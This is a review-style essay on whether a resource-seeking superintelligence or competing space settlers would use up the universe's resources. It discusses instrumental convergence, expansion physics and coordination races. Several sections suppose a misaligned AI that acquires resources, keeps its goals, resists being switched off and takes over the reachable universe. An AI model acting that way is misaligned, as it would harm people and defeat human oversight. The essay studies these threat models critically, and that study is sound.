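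Heat would do more harm to people than to a runaway machine. Warming of tens of degrees would be a catastrophe for life on Earth, while the machine could move its industry into space and spread its heat over a much larger area. The Sun's output is about 2 billion times what the Earth intercepts, which leaves room for 31 more doublings. Going from humanity's present energy use to the whole output of the Sun would therefore take about 44 doublings:

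- at one doubling a year, 44 years
- at one every two years, 88 years
- at one every ten years, 440 years

Nobody knows how fast factories in orbit could multiply, so the first two lines are extrapolations from factories in the United States. The last line uses a growth rate ten times slower than Binder's estimate and still ends within a few centuries.

Once a machine had the Sun's output, energy would hardly limit how many probes it could launch. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that 10 billion galaxies are within reach, half of Ord's number, and calculate that accelerating a one-kilogram probe for each galaxy to 99 percent of light speed would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The formula for kinetic energy at that speed gives about 14 seconds. Their figure doesn't include the energy needed to stop, which could be much larger because a probe has to carry whatever it uses to brake.

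The instructions for building an industry on arrival would take up almost none of the kilogram. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, notes that people often estimate the information in a human brain at hundreds of terabytes, while a gram of DNA can store hundreds of petabytes. The hard part is building a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, which no one has done at any size. Living things show that self-replication is possible, so step 1 of the argument requires engineering far beyond ours but no new physics.

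### Why many goals call for more resources

The standard argument that a superintelligence would want resources comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who made it in 2008, and from Bostrom. Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. So we can't assume that a very clever machine would want what we want. But Omohundro and Bostrom think we can predict that, in pursuing its goal, it would try to survive, keep that goal from changing, improve itself and acquire resources.

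One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More processors would let it calculate more digits, and processors take matter to build and energy to run. Pi has infinitely many digits, so the machine would always have a use for more of both. Each planet or star it took would also supply the means to take the next one, making expansion easier. The machine could have reason to harm people without feeling any hostility toward them, since they might try to switch it off and are made of matter it could use.

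Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that this reasoning combines the claim that resources would be useful to the machine if it had them with the claim that it would be rational for the machine to try to get them, given what it would have to give up and the chance of failure. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Step 2 of the resource argument requires the second claim, and whether it holds depends on what kind of goal the machine has.

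### Four agents

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would do what step 2 predicts. A paperclip weighs about a gram, so a star with the mass of the Sun contains enough matter for up to 2 × 10³³ of them. The agent would value the last star as much as the first, so it would have a reason to keep taking stars until reaching another one used up more potential paperclips than that star could supply. With probes that need as few resources as those described above, that point might never come.

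An agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips could still have a use for unlimited resources if it also wants to be as sure as possible that it has made them all. The fixed goal looks much safer because a million paperclips would take only a tonne of wire, but the agent might have miscounted, so it counts again. If each independent recount halves the remaining chance of error, ten recounts bring that chance below one in a thousand, and a hundred bring it below one in 10³⁰. An agent that only needs to be 99.9 percent sure stops after ten, but this one always has a use for another counting machine, and eventually for another galaxy's worth of material to build more.

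Even then it might stop early, because expansion can put the goal at risk. Suppose sending machines to another star carries a one-in-a-trillion chance that something comes back and destroys the paperclips. After 40 recounts, the chance of a miscount is smaller than that. From then on, an agent that cared only about certainty would do better not to send them. Seeking "near certainty" leads to endless expansion only if taking more resources removes more risk than it adds.

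Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about its home region would have a use for distant galaxies. It could use their resources to build computers that work out the best way to arrange its home, and to put ever stronger defences around it. Taking more keeps getting easier, so the agent might continue indefinitely even if each addition helped very little.

Olson shows that beyond a certain distance the additional help is exactly zero. Let *R* be the co-moving distance that light leaving now could ever cover, about 16.6 billion light years, and suppose that settlers travel at a constant fraction *v* of light speed. While they travel to a settlement at distance *d*, light could cover *d*/*v*. A signal home then uses up another *d*. It arrives only if

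*d*/*v* + *d* ≤ *R*

Settlers can therefore signal home from as far away as *vR*/(1 + *v*), although they eventually reach *vR*. The share of the settled volume from which they can signal home is the cube of the ratio of these distances, 1/(1 + *v*)³. The table applies this share to Ord's 20 billion galaxies.

| Speed of expansion | Galaxies settled in the end | Share that can never signal home | Galaxies that can |
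|---|---|---|---|
| Close to light speed | 20 billion | 88 percent | 2.5 billion |
| 50 percent of light speed | 2.5 billion | 70 percent | 740 million |
| 26 percent of light speed | 350 million | 50 percent | 180 million |
| 10 percent of light speed | 20 million | 25 percent | 15 million |

Up to seven-eighths of the settled volume would be useless to an agent that cared only about its home. A settlement beyond the limit could not send back a calculation or a warning. It would not help defend the home region either, since no enemy setting out from there after the settlers arrived could ever reach home. The limit is even tighter for raw materials. Ships returning at the settlers' outbound speed could reach home from only an eighth of the settled volume, whatever that speed is, the same fraction as for Ord's return trips at light speed.

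So this agent might want a couple of billion galaxies, but it would not want most of the reachable universe, which is what step 2 requires. Galaxies within that range could communicate extensively. Olson calculates that the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, one after another, before the expansion of space cut it off.

The limit applies only if every settlement continues to care about the original home. Olson notes that expansion would never stop if each settled galaxy independently found some value in settling the next. The settlers' goals could change along the way and expansion would still continue, as long as each new set of goals gave some reason to settle another galaxy. A goal of protecting "this place" might have the same effect if every copy of the machine took it to mean its own location.

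Finally, Gallow describes an easily satisfied agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or reusing your atoms would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. After the delivery, the agent has nothing left to do. But this holds only if the agent is content with an ordinary delivery. If it also wanted to be as sure as possible that you had received the milk, it would be in the same position as the agent counting its paperclips.

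### What survives the criticisms

Only the agent that wants as many paperclips as possible clearly fits step 2. To find out how typical such an agent is, Gallow accepts the orthogonality thesis as stated and supposes that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible set of desires assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, and no outcome is more likely than another to get a high number.

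On these assumptions, the machine is equally likely to prefer either of two options, even if one is taking over the galaxy and the other is gardening. With three or more options the chances can differ, but Gallow proves that each of *n* options has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the machine's choice, which is at least 25 percent each for three options.

Gallow does find some biases, including one toward options that leave less to chance. Suppose an option leads to various outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. If the machine's random desires follow a bell curve, our uncertainty about how much it will value the option is proportional to √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …). The square root is 1 for an option with a single certain outcome and ½ for one that spreads its chances evenly over four. The greater the uncertainty, the more likely the machine is to rank the option best among several,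 and also to rank it worst.

The machine would also tend to keep its options open. Suppose it sees five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has only a one-in-five chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait. For a similar reason, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, since a later self with different desires might choose something it doesn't want now.

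Gallow warns against equating keeping options open with gathering resources. He imagines a machine that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias toward having more choices later makes the machine likely to play, despite a one-in-six risk of destruction. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false, and gives at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

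How much this matters depends on the assumption of random desires, which Gallow grants to Bostrom for the sake of argument. People are unlikely to choose an AI system's goals at random, and Gallow himself notes that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. Many things people would ask of a superintelligence, such as higher profits or longer lives, have no natural stopping point, so realistic training could make a desire for resources much more common than it would be if desires were random. Training could also make that desire rarer, if developers trained their systems to finish a limited job and stop.

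*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions a different part of the thesis. It argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two kinds it examines supports the conclusion that a superintelligence would be dangerous. On one of them, roughly, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely. That might not be enough to justify the action. Another galaxy of counting machines would make the paperclip counter more likely to succeed, but by so little that almost any drawback would outweigh the gain.

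*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue any goal it has. If so, a perfectly rational machine could lose interest in expansion during the millions of years that expansion takes. But this objection concerns what rationality requires. It is less useful for predicting behaviour, because a machine that chooses its actions by how well they serve its present goal will usually predict that changing the goal would serve that goal badly.

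Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. States also seek power but don't obliterate all their competitors, perhaps partly because they care at least modestly about people in other countries. This argument gives more reason to expect that humans would survive than that an AI would leave the universe's resources alone. The Sun is one of at least 10²¹ stars within reach, so a machine that cared even slightly about humans could leave them the whole solar system with very little effect on its other goals. It could then take everything else, as step 2 says.

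A conditional claim remains after these criticisms. An agent will try to take most of what it can reach if its goal has no upper limit and is not tied to one place, and if taking more helps the goal more than it hinders it. None of these critics denies that such goals are possible. Bostrom's argument does not show that most goals are like this, but one such agent would be enough for the resource scenario if it had the means to expand and nobody stopped it.

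### Wanting to hold resources and wanting to spend them

Even an agent with every reason to take a galaxy might have no reason to use it up soon. The agent guarding its home region would hoard energy to power its defences for as long as it wants the home to last. The one that counts paperclips would keep a reserve for repairs and recounts. The machine calculating pi would save its energy until the universe cools, when each unit would yield more digits, for the reason Sandberg and his colleagues give.

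The agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would start converting matter sooner, but it would dissipate little of the matter's energy. Fusing hydrogen into iron releases slightly less than 1 percent of the hydrogen's mass as energy. The rest would stay in the paperclips, and someone with the right technology might still be able to extract it as energy.

An impatient agent might spend everything nearby quickly, but it would find distant resources almost worthless. Suppose it values a paperclip 1 percent less for each year it has to wait. The far side of the Milky Way is 75,000 years away at light speed, so a paperclip made there would be worth about 10⁻³²⁷ of one made today. A hundred billion stars like the Sun contain enough matter for 2 × 10⁴⁴ paperclips, which would all be worth far less than a single paperclip made on Earth today. Such an agent might strip the solar system and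 its neighbourhood, but it would have no reason to send probes across the galaxy.

An agent would value a paperclip in the Andromeda galaxy at least half as much as one on Earth only if its annual discount were less than about one part in 3.6 million. At that rate, saving a unit of free energy for 100,000 years would reduce its value by less than 3 percent. An agent patient enough to settle other galaxies would therefore lose very little by saving what it found there, and it would gain by waiting if a colder universe made the energy more useful. This is a problem for the exhaustion argument, which needs an agent that will wait millions of years to reach a resource and then use it up at once.

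Even a very patient superintelligence might do better to use energy early if it risked losing its resources by waiting. If it had a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing a galaxy it held, it would have only about an even chance of still holding that galaxy after 700,000 years. In an otherwise empty galaxy, the most likely source of such a risk would be another agent that wanted the same resources.

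## Would competition waste the resources?

When two agents want the same galaxy, both have a reason to hurry, even if both would rather save the energy. Fishing fleets can empty a sea in the same way, even though every captain would prefer that some fish remained. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. It is the strongest argument that resources would be wasted, because it applies even if no agent wants the waste.

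### Hanson's race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asks how settlers would behave after spreading from star to star for a very long time. He assumes that nothing travels faster than light, and that technology has stopped improving and is available to everyone. Settlers want different things, and each colony decides for itself when to send out probes, how many and how fast. Nobody can enforce property rights in a star system that no one has reached, so it goes to whoever arrives first.

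Under these assumptions, selection favors fast expansion, whatever the settlers originally wanted. The colonies that move outward fastest claim the next stars, and their descendants, who share their habits, do the same. After enough generations, everyone at the leading edge descends from the fastest settlers and behaves as they did.

Hanson works this out with a formula for the number of new colonies that each colony founds on average:

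*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Here *R* is the stock of resources a colony has built up when it launches, *C* is the amount of resources one probe requires, and *A* is the number of probes that must set out for one to arrive. At the leading edge, *G* has to equal 1. If *G* were 2, a colony could launch a little earlier or aim its probes a little farther and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge.

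Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one probe and doubles them every 10 years. Each trip covers 100 light years at half the speed of light, and one probe in a thousand survives. A colony that launches after 100 years has about a thousand probes and founds one new colony, so its line advances 100 light years every 300 years, or at a third of light speed. A colony that waits 200 years has a million probes and could found a thousand new colonies, but its line advances at only a quarter of light speed. After 12,000 years, the faster line is 4,000 light years out and the slower one 3,000, so the stars in between are taken before the slower line reaches them.

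Nearly all probes fail in such a race, so settlers would devote a lot of resources to making them tougher. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain probes are worth as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. Any resources a colony put into comfort, art or saving for the future would slow it down.

Hanson predicts that the settlers would leave behind "large quiet regions with vast unused resources", although the title of the paper suggests they would leave nothing. Very few colonists would remain far behind the frontier, and they would be too busy trying to catch up to take on slow extraction projects. *Against the Empire* (2008), which argues that advanced civilisations would do better not to behave like expanding empires, predicts an outcome closer to Hanson's title, with a front of industrial activity around a "largely exhausted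 volume of space" where a few agents stay behind to manage the long-term resources.

Hanson does not estimate what share of the resources the race would burn, and his assumptions are consistent with almost any share. If settlers wasted all the light of a star like the Sun throughout a million-year race, they would lose less than a ten-millionth of the star's mass-energy, and the star would have given off that light anyway. If they could turn whole stars into fuel within a few years, they might lose nearly everything. The loss therefore depends on how fast a colony can use up a star, and also on which settlers selection puts at the front.

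### The last chance to coordinate

Hanson's later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), describes how the same race might look a million years from now. It says more about what could prevent the race. Colonisation would be slow if a strong central government kept all colonists to nearly the same personality for a million years, and that personality preferred slow colonisation.

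The crucial period for such coordination begins when competitive interstellar travel first becomes possible. While the economy around the Earth is still growing or innovating rapidly, richer and more advanced expeditions can be sent to overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows, those who left first have the same technology as their pursuers and a head start. After enough different groups have left, threats and rewards from home can no longer influence the groups at the frontier.

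Hanson claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5 percent chance of fitting at least 5 percent of our descendants. He also thinks colonists could find value, nobility and happiness in their hard lives, so even resources spent on the race might support some lives worth living.

He assumes that no probe can reliably and rapidly travel a million light years in a single voyage. This matters a great deal because settlers then have to stop often, build up resources and launch again, so selection can act over many generations.

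### Locusts and Eudaimonians

In 2012, Carl Shulman answered Hanson with a story about two civilisations that start to spread from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expanding as quickly as possible, and the worlds they create contain little welfare or even net suffering. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. If the Locusts were bound to win nearly everything, there would be little point in trying to save the rest.

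Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can put off the good lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies. Until then, they use their resources only to expand, so they expand about as fast as the Locusts.

To do this, their probes need only some extra instructions. Any probe has to carry blueprints, astronomical data and an AI to run the project, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) in all. Shulman suggests that instructions for after the race might add a billionth to this. Since data would be a small part of a probe's mass, the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, which is less than four days' travel at close to light speed. Random differences in the spacing of stars would affect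 the race far more.

The horizon ends the race after a few billion light years, long before such a small handicap matters. In an endless universe, the handicap would grow to a trillion light years over a distance of a trillion trillion light years, and the Locusts would have time to surround their rivals and take everything beyond.

The Eudaimonians' goals also have to stay the same during the journey. Living things evolve partly because they make mistakes when copying their genes. A probe could carry several copies of its instructions, compare them and correct any differences, which would make lasting mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in animals.

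Finally, Shulman argues that burning resources brings less and less benefit as space fills up. His examples include taking apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of reaching the frontier, and clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that help the leaders go very slightly faster. The Eudaimonians might do some of this early on, when a small gain in speed could win them many galaxies, but they would have no reason to continue once nearly every galaxy has an owner.

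Most of the reachable volume is near its edge, which favours the Eudaimonians. Even if both civilisations burned everything they reached until they had covered 90 percent of the distance, a much more pessimistic assumption than Shulman's, the remaining shell would contain 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, of the volume. An even split would leave the Eudaimonians with nearly 14 percent of the reachable galaxies.

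Hanson accepted that the strategy could work for a group that controlled a large part of the early frontier, but he said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and wait to use each system for its own purposes until that system was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Self-control may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person, but someone would have to program it before the first launch.

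The Eudaimonians would also have to defend the resources they had won. If defence used up all the resources, none would be left for good lives. If they were unsure whether their defence would succeed, they might do best to create those lives quickly, which would exhaust the resources early without wasting them.

### What extra speed costs

Sandberg looked at the physics of such a race. Suppose a group has resources of mass *R*, turns a share *f* of them into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. It then has energy (1 − *f*)*Rc*², where *c* is the speed of light. Accelerating probes with a total mass of *fR* takes (*γ* − 1)*fRc*², where *γ* (gamma) is a factor that equals 1 at rest and grows without limit as speed approaches *c*. Setting the two equal gives

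*γ* − 1 = (1 − *f*)/*f*, so *γ* = 1/*f*

In relativity, the speed that corresponds to a given *γ* is *c*√(1 − 1/*γ*²). Substituting 1/*f* for *γ* turns this into

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

The table applies the formula to a trip of a million light years, ignoring the time needed to speed up and brake.

| Share of the mass made into probes | Speed as a percentage of light speed | How long after light the probes arrive |
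|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43.6 | 1.3 million years |
| 0.5 | 86.6 | 155,000 years |
| 0.1 | 99.5 | 5,000 years |
| 0.01 | 99.995 | 50 years |
| 0.001 | 99.99995 | 6 months |

A group that burns half its stock gets most of the available speed. Going from the fourth row to the fifth means sending a tenth as many probes to arrive about 50 years sooner on a million-year journey. A group with no competitors would rarely do this, but one with a close rival might, since 50 years could decide who gets a galaxy.

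Sandberg also asks how a group should divide its energy among targets spread evenly through a sphere to reach the last of them as early as possible. All its probes should arrive at the same time, because any energy used to make some arrive earlier could instead speed up the last ones. A probe going half as far therefore travels at half the speed. At best, the farthest probes travel at almost the speed of light, and the average *γ* across the sphere is then 3π/4, or about 2.36.

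The group has enough energy to give its probes an average *γ* of 1/*f*, so the best share to make into probes is 4/(3π), or about 0.42. A larger share would leave too little energy to reach the edge on time, and a smaller one would mean fewer or lighter probes than the group could have launched. Sandberg's optimum of about 0.27 does not solve his equation and seems to come from a lost factor of two. With either figure, more than half of the launch stock goes into propulsion.

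Launching the probes would take few resources compared with what they could reach. Sandberg calculates that the resources of a single solar system could launch at least 5 million kilograms of probes for each of 10²² stars at *γ* = 3.7, about 96 percent of light speed. He concludes that his results do not support the view that large-scale space settlement would waste significant resources.

### Races between two groups

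Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins everything. The stronger group sends probes of the same mass to the same targets and uses its surplus to make them faster. The weaker group could instead aim a few very fast probes at the best targets, but the stronger group could do the same if it noticed, so the weaker group's best hope is to keep its plans secret.

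A group can also win by stopping to gather resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, the stronger group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and sends a probe straight to a target 200 light years away, which takes 240 years. A direct probe from the weaker group would reach only 55 percent of light speed and take 361 years. If the weaker group first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can get there in 214 years. It loses if it gathers for less than seven years or more than 40. The stronger group could have done the same, so both have a reason to use up the resources near home.

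The amount worth burning is limited, though, because dust and radiation eventually make it pointless to go any faster. At 99 percent of light speed, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. Sandberg calculates that even for an extreme speed, where *γ* is 100 million, a group would need to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as for *γ* = 2. The solar system is enough for *γ* = 2, so about 100 million solar systems, or at most a ten-trillionth of the reachable stars, would be enough for the extreme speed.

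The one exception is when both groups have reached the highest practical speed. Neither can then get ahead by going faster, but each can send more probes in the hope that one arrives first. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets. A group can put any amount of resources into them, so this could in principle use up all of them.

He pays less attention to fighting over systems that already have owners, because he assumes they are safe. An owner who can turn matter into energy can threaten to destroy everything before an invader gets it. The invader would then have spent resources on the attack and gained none, so a rational invader would stay away unless it wanted something other than resources. This scorched-earth defence preserves resources as long as everyone believes the threat, but if someone attacks anyway, the resources are destroyed. It might also be hard to carry out in time.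 The defenders would see an invader that set out from 1,000 light years away at 99 percent of light speed only about ten years before it arrived, so they would have to keep the means of destruction ready.

### One long trip or many short ones

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a way to settle the universe with hardly any stops, whereas Hanson's settlers stop at star after star. Machines take Mercury apart and build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun from the material. The first collectors power the mining that produces more of them, so the job takes about 31 years, and most of the planet is mined in the last four. The swarm then launches at least one probe directly at every galaxy within reach.

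Each probe carries a self-copying machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg suppose could weigh 30 grams. Most of the launch mass is needed to slow the machine down at its destination, so the resources needed for each launch depend on the type of rocket.

| Rocket used for braking | Launch speed as a percentage of light speed | Galaxies targeted | Probes sent to each | Time the swarm needs to power all the launches |
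|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |

If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes instead, the launches would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 900 to 11,400 years. Six hours of the Sun's output is about one part in 20 million billion of its mass-energy. Under this scheme, settlers would reach the galaxies with practically all of their resources intact.

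On arrival, a machine builds another swarm and launches probes at the stars of its new galaxy. Two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star, so selection has little time to act. Suppose wasteful settlers leave 1 percent more descendants per generation than thrifty ones. After a thousand generations of short trips, the wasteful settlers would have multiplied about 21,000 times as much as the thrifty ones, but after two generations the difference would be only 2 percent. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that there would be no tendency to waste resources and that the founders could control the settlement more easily.

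Their reply to Hanson depends on probes being able to cross vast distances without stopping, and they name dust between the galaxies as one of the weakest points of the design. At 99 percent of light speed, they calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant targets. That number grows exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. Ten times as much dust would raise it to 31 to the tenth power, or hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy. Settlers would then have to make shorter trips, and the race would look more like the one Hanson describes.

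*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the direct launch would lose to probes that gather matter and copy themselves during the trip. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes do nothing on the way and then need tens of thousands of years to spread across each galaxy. Probes that multiplied during the trip could reach all parts of a galaxy at once. A passive probe that arrived 10,000 years earlier could by then have claimed at most the stars within 10,000 light years, a small part of a galaxy 100,000 light years across.

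The post's concern is that such probes would burn a large proportion of all resources, perhaps most, as rocket fuel. A fast probe has to accelerate matter at rest to the probe's own speed before using it. Accelerating one kilogram to 99 percent of light speed takes the energy in about six more kilograms, even if matter is converted to energy perfectly. The probe also pushes other matter backwards, which makes that matter harder for anyone following at high speed to use. The fastest probes would reach unused matter first, so every probe would have a reason to go faster.

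A commenter replies that gathering matter would slow a probe down, and that going from 99 to 99.9 percent of light speed takes an enormous amount of energy for very little extra speed. A probe at the higher speed has about three and a half times the kinetic energy but moves only 0.9 percent faster, so a detour to pick up fuel could easily take more time than it saves. The post's author accepts that the speed gained has to outweigh the stops, and expects probes could stop rarely enough to average more than 90 percent of light speed. Nobody in the discussion calculates whether stopping for fuel would be faster than a direct launch, so the claim that most resources would be burned is still a guess.

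### Fighting for a share

The argument resumed in 2026 under a LessWrong post by Wei Dai, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. The post disputes an idea from an earlier essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1 percent. If humans can copy any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, they might hope to end up with at least 99 percent of the universe.

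Dai points out that this works only if one side's loss is always the other's gain. In his counterexample, two players, A and B, compete for a prize. A player who presses a button has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining the prize for both. A goes first and can press, pass or surrender. If A passes, B has the same choice, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning. Both players value winning at 3 and ruin at 0. A also values a win for B at 2, but B values a win for A at 0.

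If B gets a turn, B will press the button, because 60 percent of 3 is more than 50 percent of 3. Passing is then worth only 1.2 to A (60 percent of 2), while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. No resources burn, but A, who cared more about avoiding ruin, gets none of them. A civilisation that would rather lose a galaxy to a rival than see it destroyed is in the same position when the rival threatens to destroy the galaxy.

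In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls wasteful races possible but pretty unlikely. As he understands it, a very small fraction of resources is enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more would not help. He adds that he has not looked into it seriously and might be completely wrong. He also expects negotiation to be easy because few of the parties would have values like those of the Locusts.

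Dai answers that competitors could spend their resources on more ships, including warships, instead of on more speed. He offers a simple model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If A burns an amount *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

(½ − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The first part is what A has left at home, and the second is A's share of the new galaxy. A does best by burning until one more unit burned would bring in exactly one unit, which happens when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. The players are identical, so *a* = *b*, and both equal ¼. Each burns half of what it owned, and together they lose a quarter of the two galaxies. They then split the new galaxy evenly, as they would have if neither had burned anything, so each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy instead of a whole one.

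The share of resources burned depends on the number of competitors and the size of the prize. By the same reasoning, ten equal players would burn 90 percent of the first galaxy, or 45 percent of the total. If two players compete for nine new galaxies instead of one, they burn all of the first galaxy, but that is only a tenth of the total. A few long trips would therefore waste less than many short ones, because each prize would be much larger than the stock available to burn for it. In a long series of small contests, two players could burn half of each prize and ten players nine-tenths, and most of the reachable universe might be burned this way.

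All of this assumes that burning twice as much gives a player a proportionately larger claim. Burning more to gain speed soon brings only tiny gains, though the assumption might hold for warships or lottery tickets. Dai therefore shows how a race could waste a large share of the resources, but not that it would. The answer depends mostly on two unknowns: how far a probe can travel without stopping, and how quickly settlers can turn a star into something that helps them win the next one.

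### Who could prevent the waste?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi treats the race into space as an example of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He thinks this may have happened with the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies tended to win when the two fought over territory.

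Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future, meaning one decided by competition: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or such a strong advantage for defenders that each party could ignore the others. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, it is at least as likely as all three failing to appear. Someone who gives each an even chance, assuming the ones before it have failed, should therefore put the chance of an evolutionary future at one in eight or higher. Assadi does not defend any particular number, but argues that a person would need to be very confident in at least one of the three to dismiss the danger.

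Strong defence would not be enough to stop competition from wasting resources in space. Hanson assumes in his 2008 chapter that even a moderately developed colony can fend off invaders with few resources, but his settlers still race to claim systems that nobody owns yet. Defence would protect whatever was left once every system had an owner. To prevent waste before then, the settlers would need an agreement or a single controller.

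In Dai's model, the players could avoid all of the loss by agreeing in advance to split the second galaxy. A similar agreement might divide the sky into regions so that nobody gained by arriving first. But Sandberg warns that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances, so settlers who lose contact under bad rules, or none at all, could cause major waste. The parties would have to settle the terms before launch, and probably inspect each other's probes to check that they were programmed to obey.

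Anyone who left secretly could defeat such an agreement. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a group trying to escape needs only a few fast probes, which may be too far away to catch by the time anyone knows their direction. The surest way to prevent this would be for a dominant group to get everywhere first, by sending "police probes" to most of the reachable galaxies. The probes would use almost no resources there and would stop anyone else from starting a race. Sending them would take a few hours of the Sun's output, far less than the race itself would use, but everyone would have to live with whatever rules the probes enforced.

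A single controller could do the same without anyone's consent. One commenter on *Relativistic Colonization* concludes that it would be better if a single dominant agent arose before anyone developed powerful space technology, and so perhaps better if AI progress were fast. The post's author dislikes the idea of a single agent and prefers to ask what kind of coordination would prevent the race. Assadi also warns that attempts to stop competitive pressures may fail and may create serious risks of their own.

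A lone runaway superintelligence would be a controller of this kind. Apart from any civilisations from elsewhere, it would have no one to race, so competition would give it no reason to burn resources for speed. The tragedy of the commons is more likely if several superintelligences, or several groups of people with their own AI systems, reach space at about the same time.

Even a lone system might eventually create its own rivals, because its distant settlements could not stay in contact with home and might compete with each other if their goals changed. Shulman's error-correcting copies and Armstrong and Sandberg's long trips both make this less likely. Assadi similarly argues that AI systems could keep a civilisation's values stable, because they need not age or die and someone could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. These safeguards would work equally well for a system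 whose only goal was to make paperclips. It could complete the whole expansion with the galaxies' resources almost unused, then turn them into paperclips.

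## Is a future whose resources are used early worth less?

An agent that conserves every galaxy's resources and then turns them into paperclips uses those resources late but badly. The opposite case, in which someone uses the resources early but well, is the one that tests the exhaustion argument. If that future still has great value, using up resources early is not enough to make a future worthless.

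### The same energy in a thousand years or a trillion

Two hypothetical civilisations each have 10³⁷ joules of free energy, about as much as the Sun gives off in 800 years. In both, a good life takes 10¹³ joules, or 4 kilowatts for 80 years. That is nearly twice the power an average person uses today. Each stock is enough for 10²⁴ lives, which matches Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the number of future people. The fast civilisation uses up its stock in 1,000 years, and the slow one in a trillion years.

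| | Fast civilisation | Slow civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the energy runs out | 1,000 years | 1 trillion years |
| Power | about 80 percent of the Sun's output | nearly twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| People alive at once | 8 × 10²² | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Good lives in all | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

Physical laws allow both rates. The fast civilisation would need collectors around most of the Sun. The slow one could store its energy as hydrogen for fusion, which would take less than a hundred-thousandth of the mass of Jupiter.

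If value is additive, the two futures are equally good, even though empty ages follow the fast civilisation. It likewise made no difference whether the owner of 1,000 units spent them quickly or slowly on good lives.

Someone alive in the fast civilisation's last decade would have almost no future left to protect, so longtermism's premise that vast numbers of people are still to come would be false for them. But people today are deciding before the first year, when all 10²⁴ lives are still ahead whether resources are used quickly or slowly.

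### Fast minds and cold minds

Calendar time is also a poor measure of how much living a period contains. A mind that runs on a computer might think much faster than a brain, and so live many subjective years (years as the mind experiences them) in one calendar year. At a billion times human speed, an 80-year life would take two and a half seconds, and 1,000 calendar years would contain a trillion subjective years. A civilisation of such minds would need far less calendar time than a civilisation of ordinary people to experience an equally long history.

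Minds this fast would have to live close together, because light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the width of the Earth, which they would experience as more than a year. Minds could also run very slowly. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation the size of a supercluster, which a message takes 326 million years to cross. If its members' experience slows along with their computation, they won't notice the slowness.

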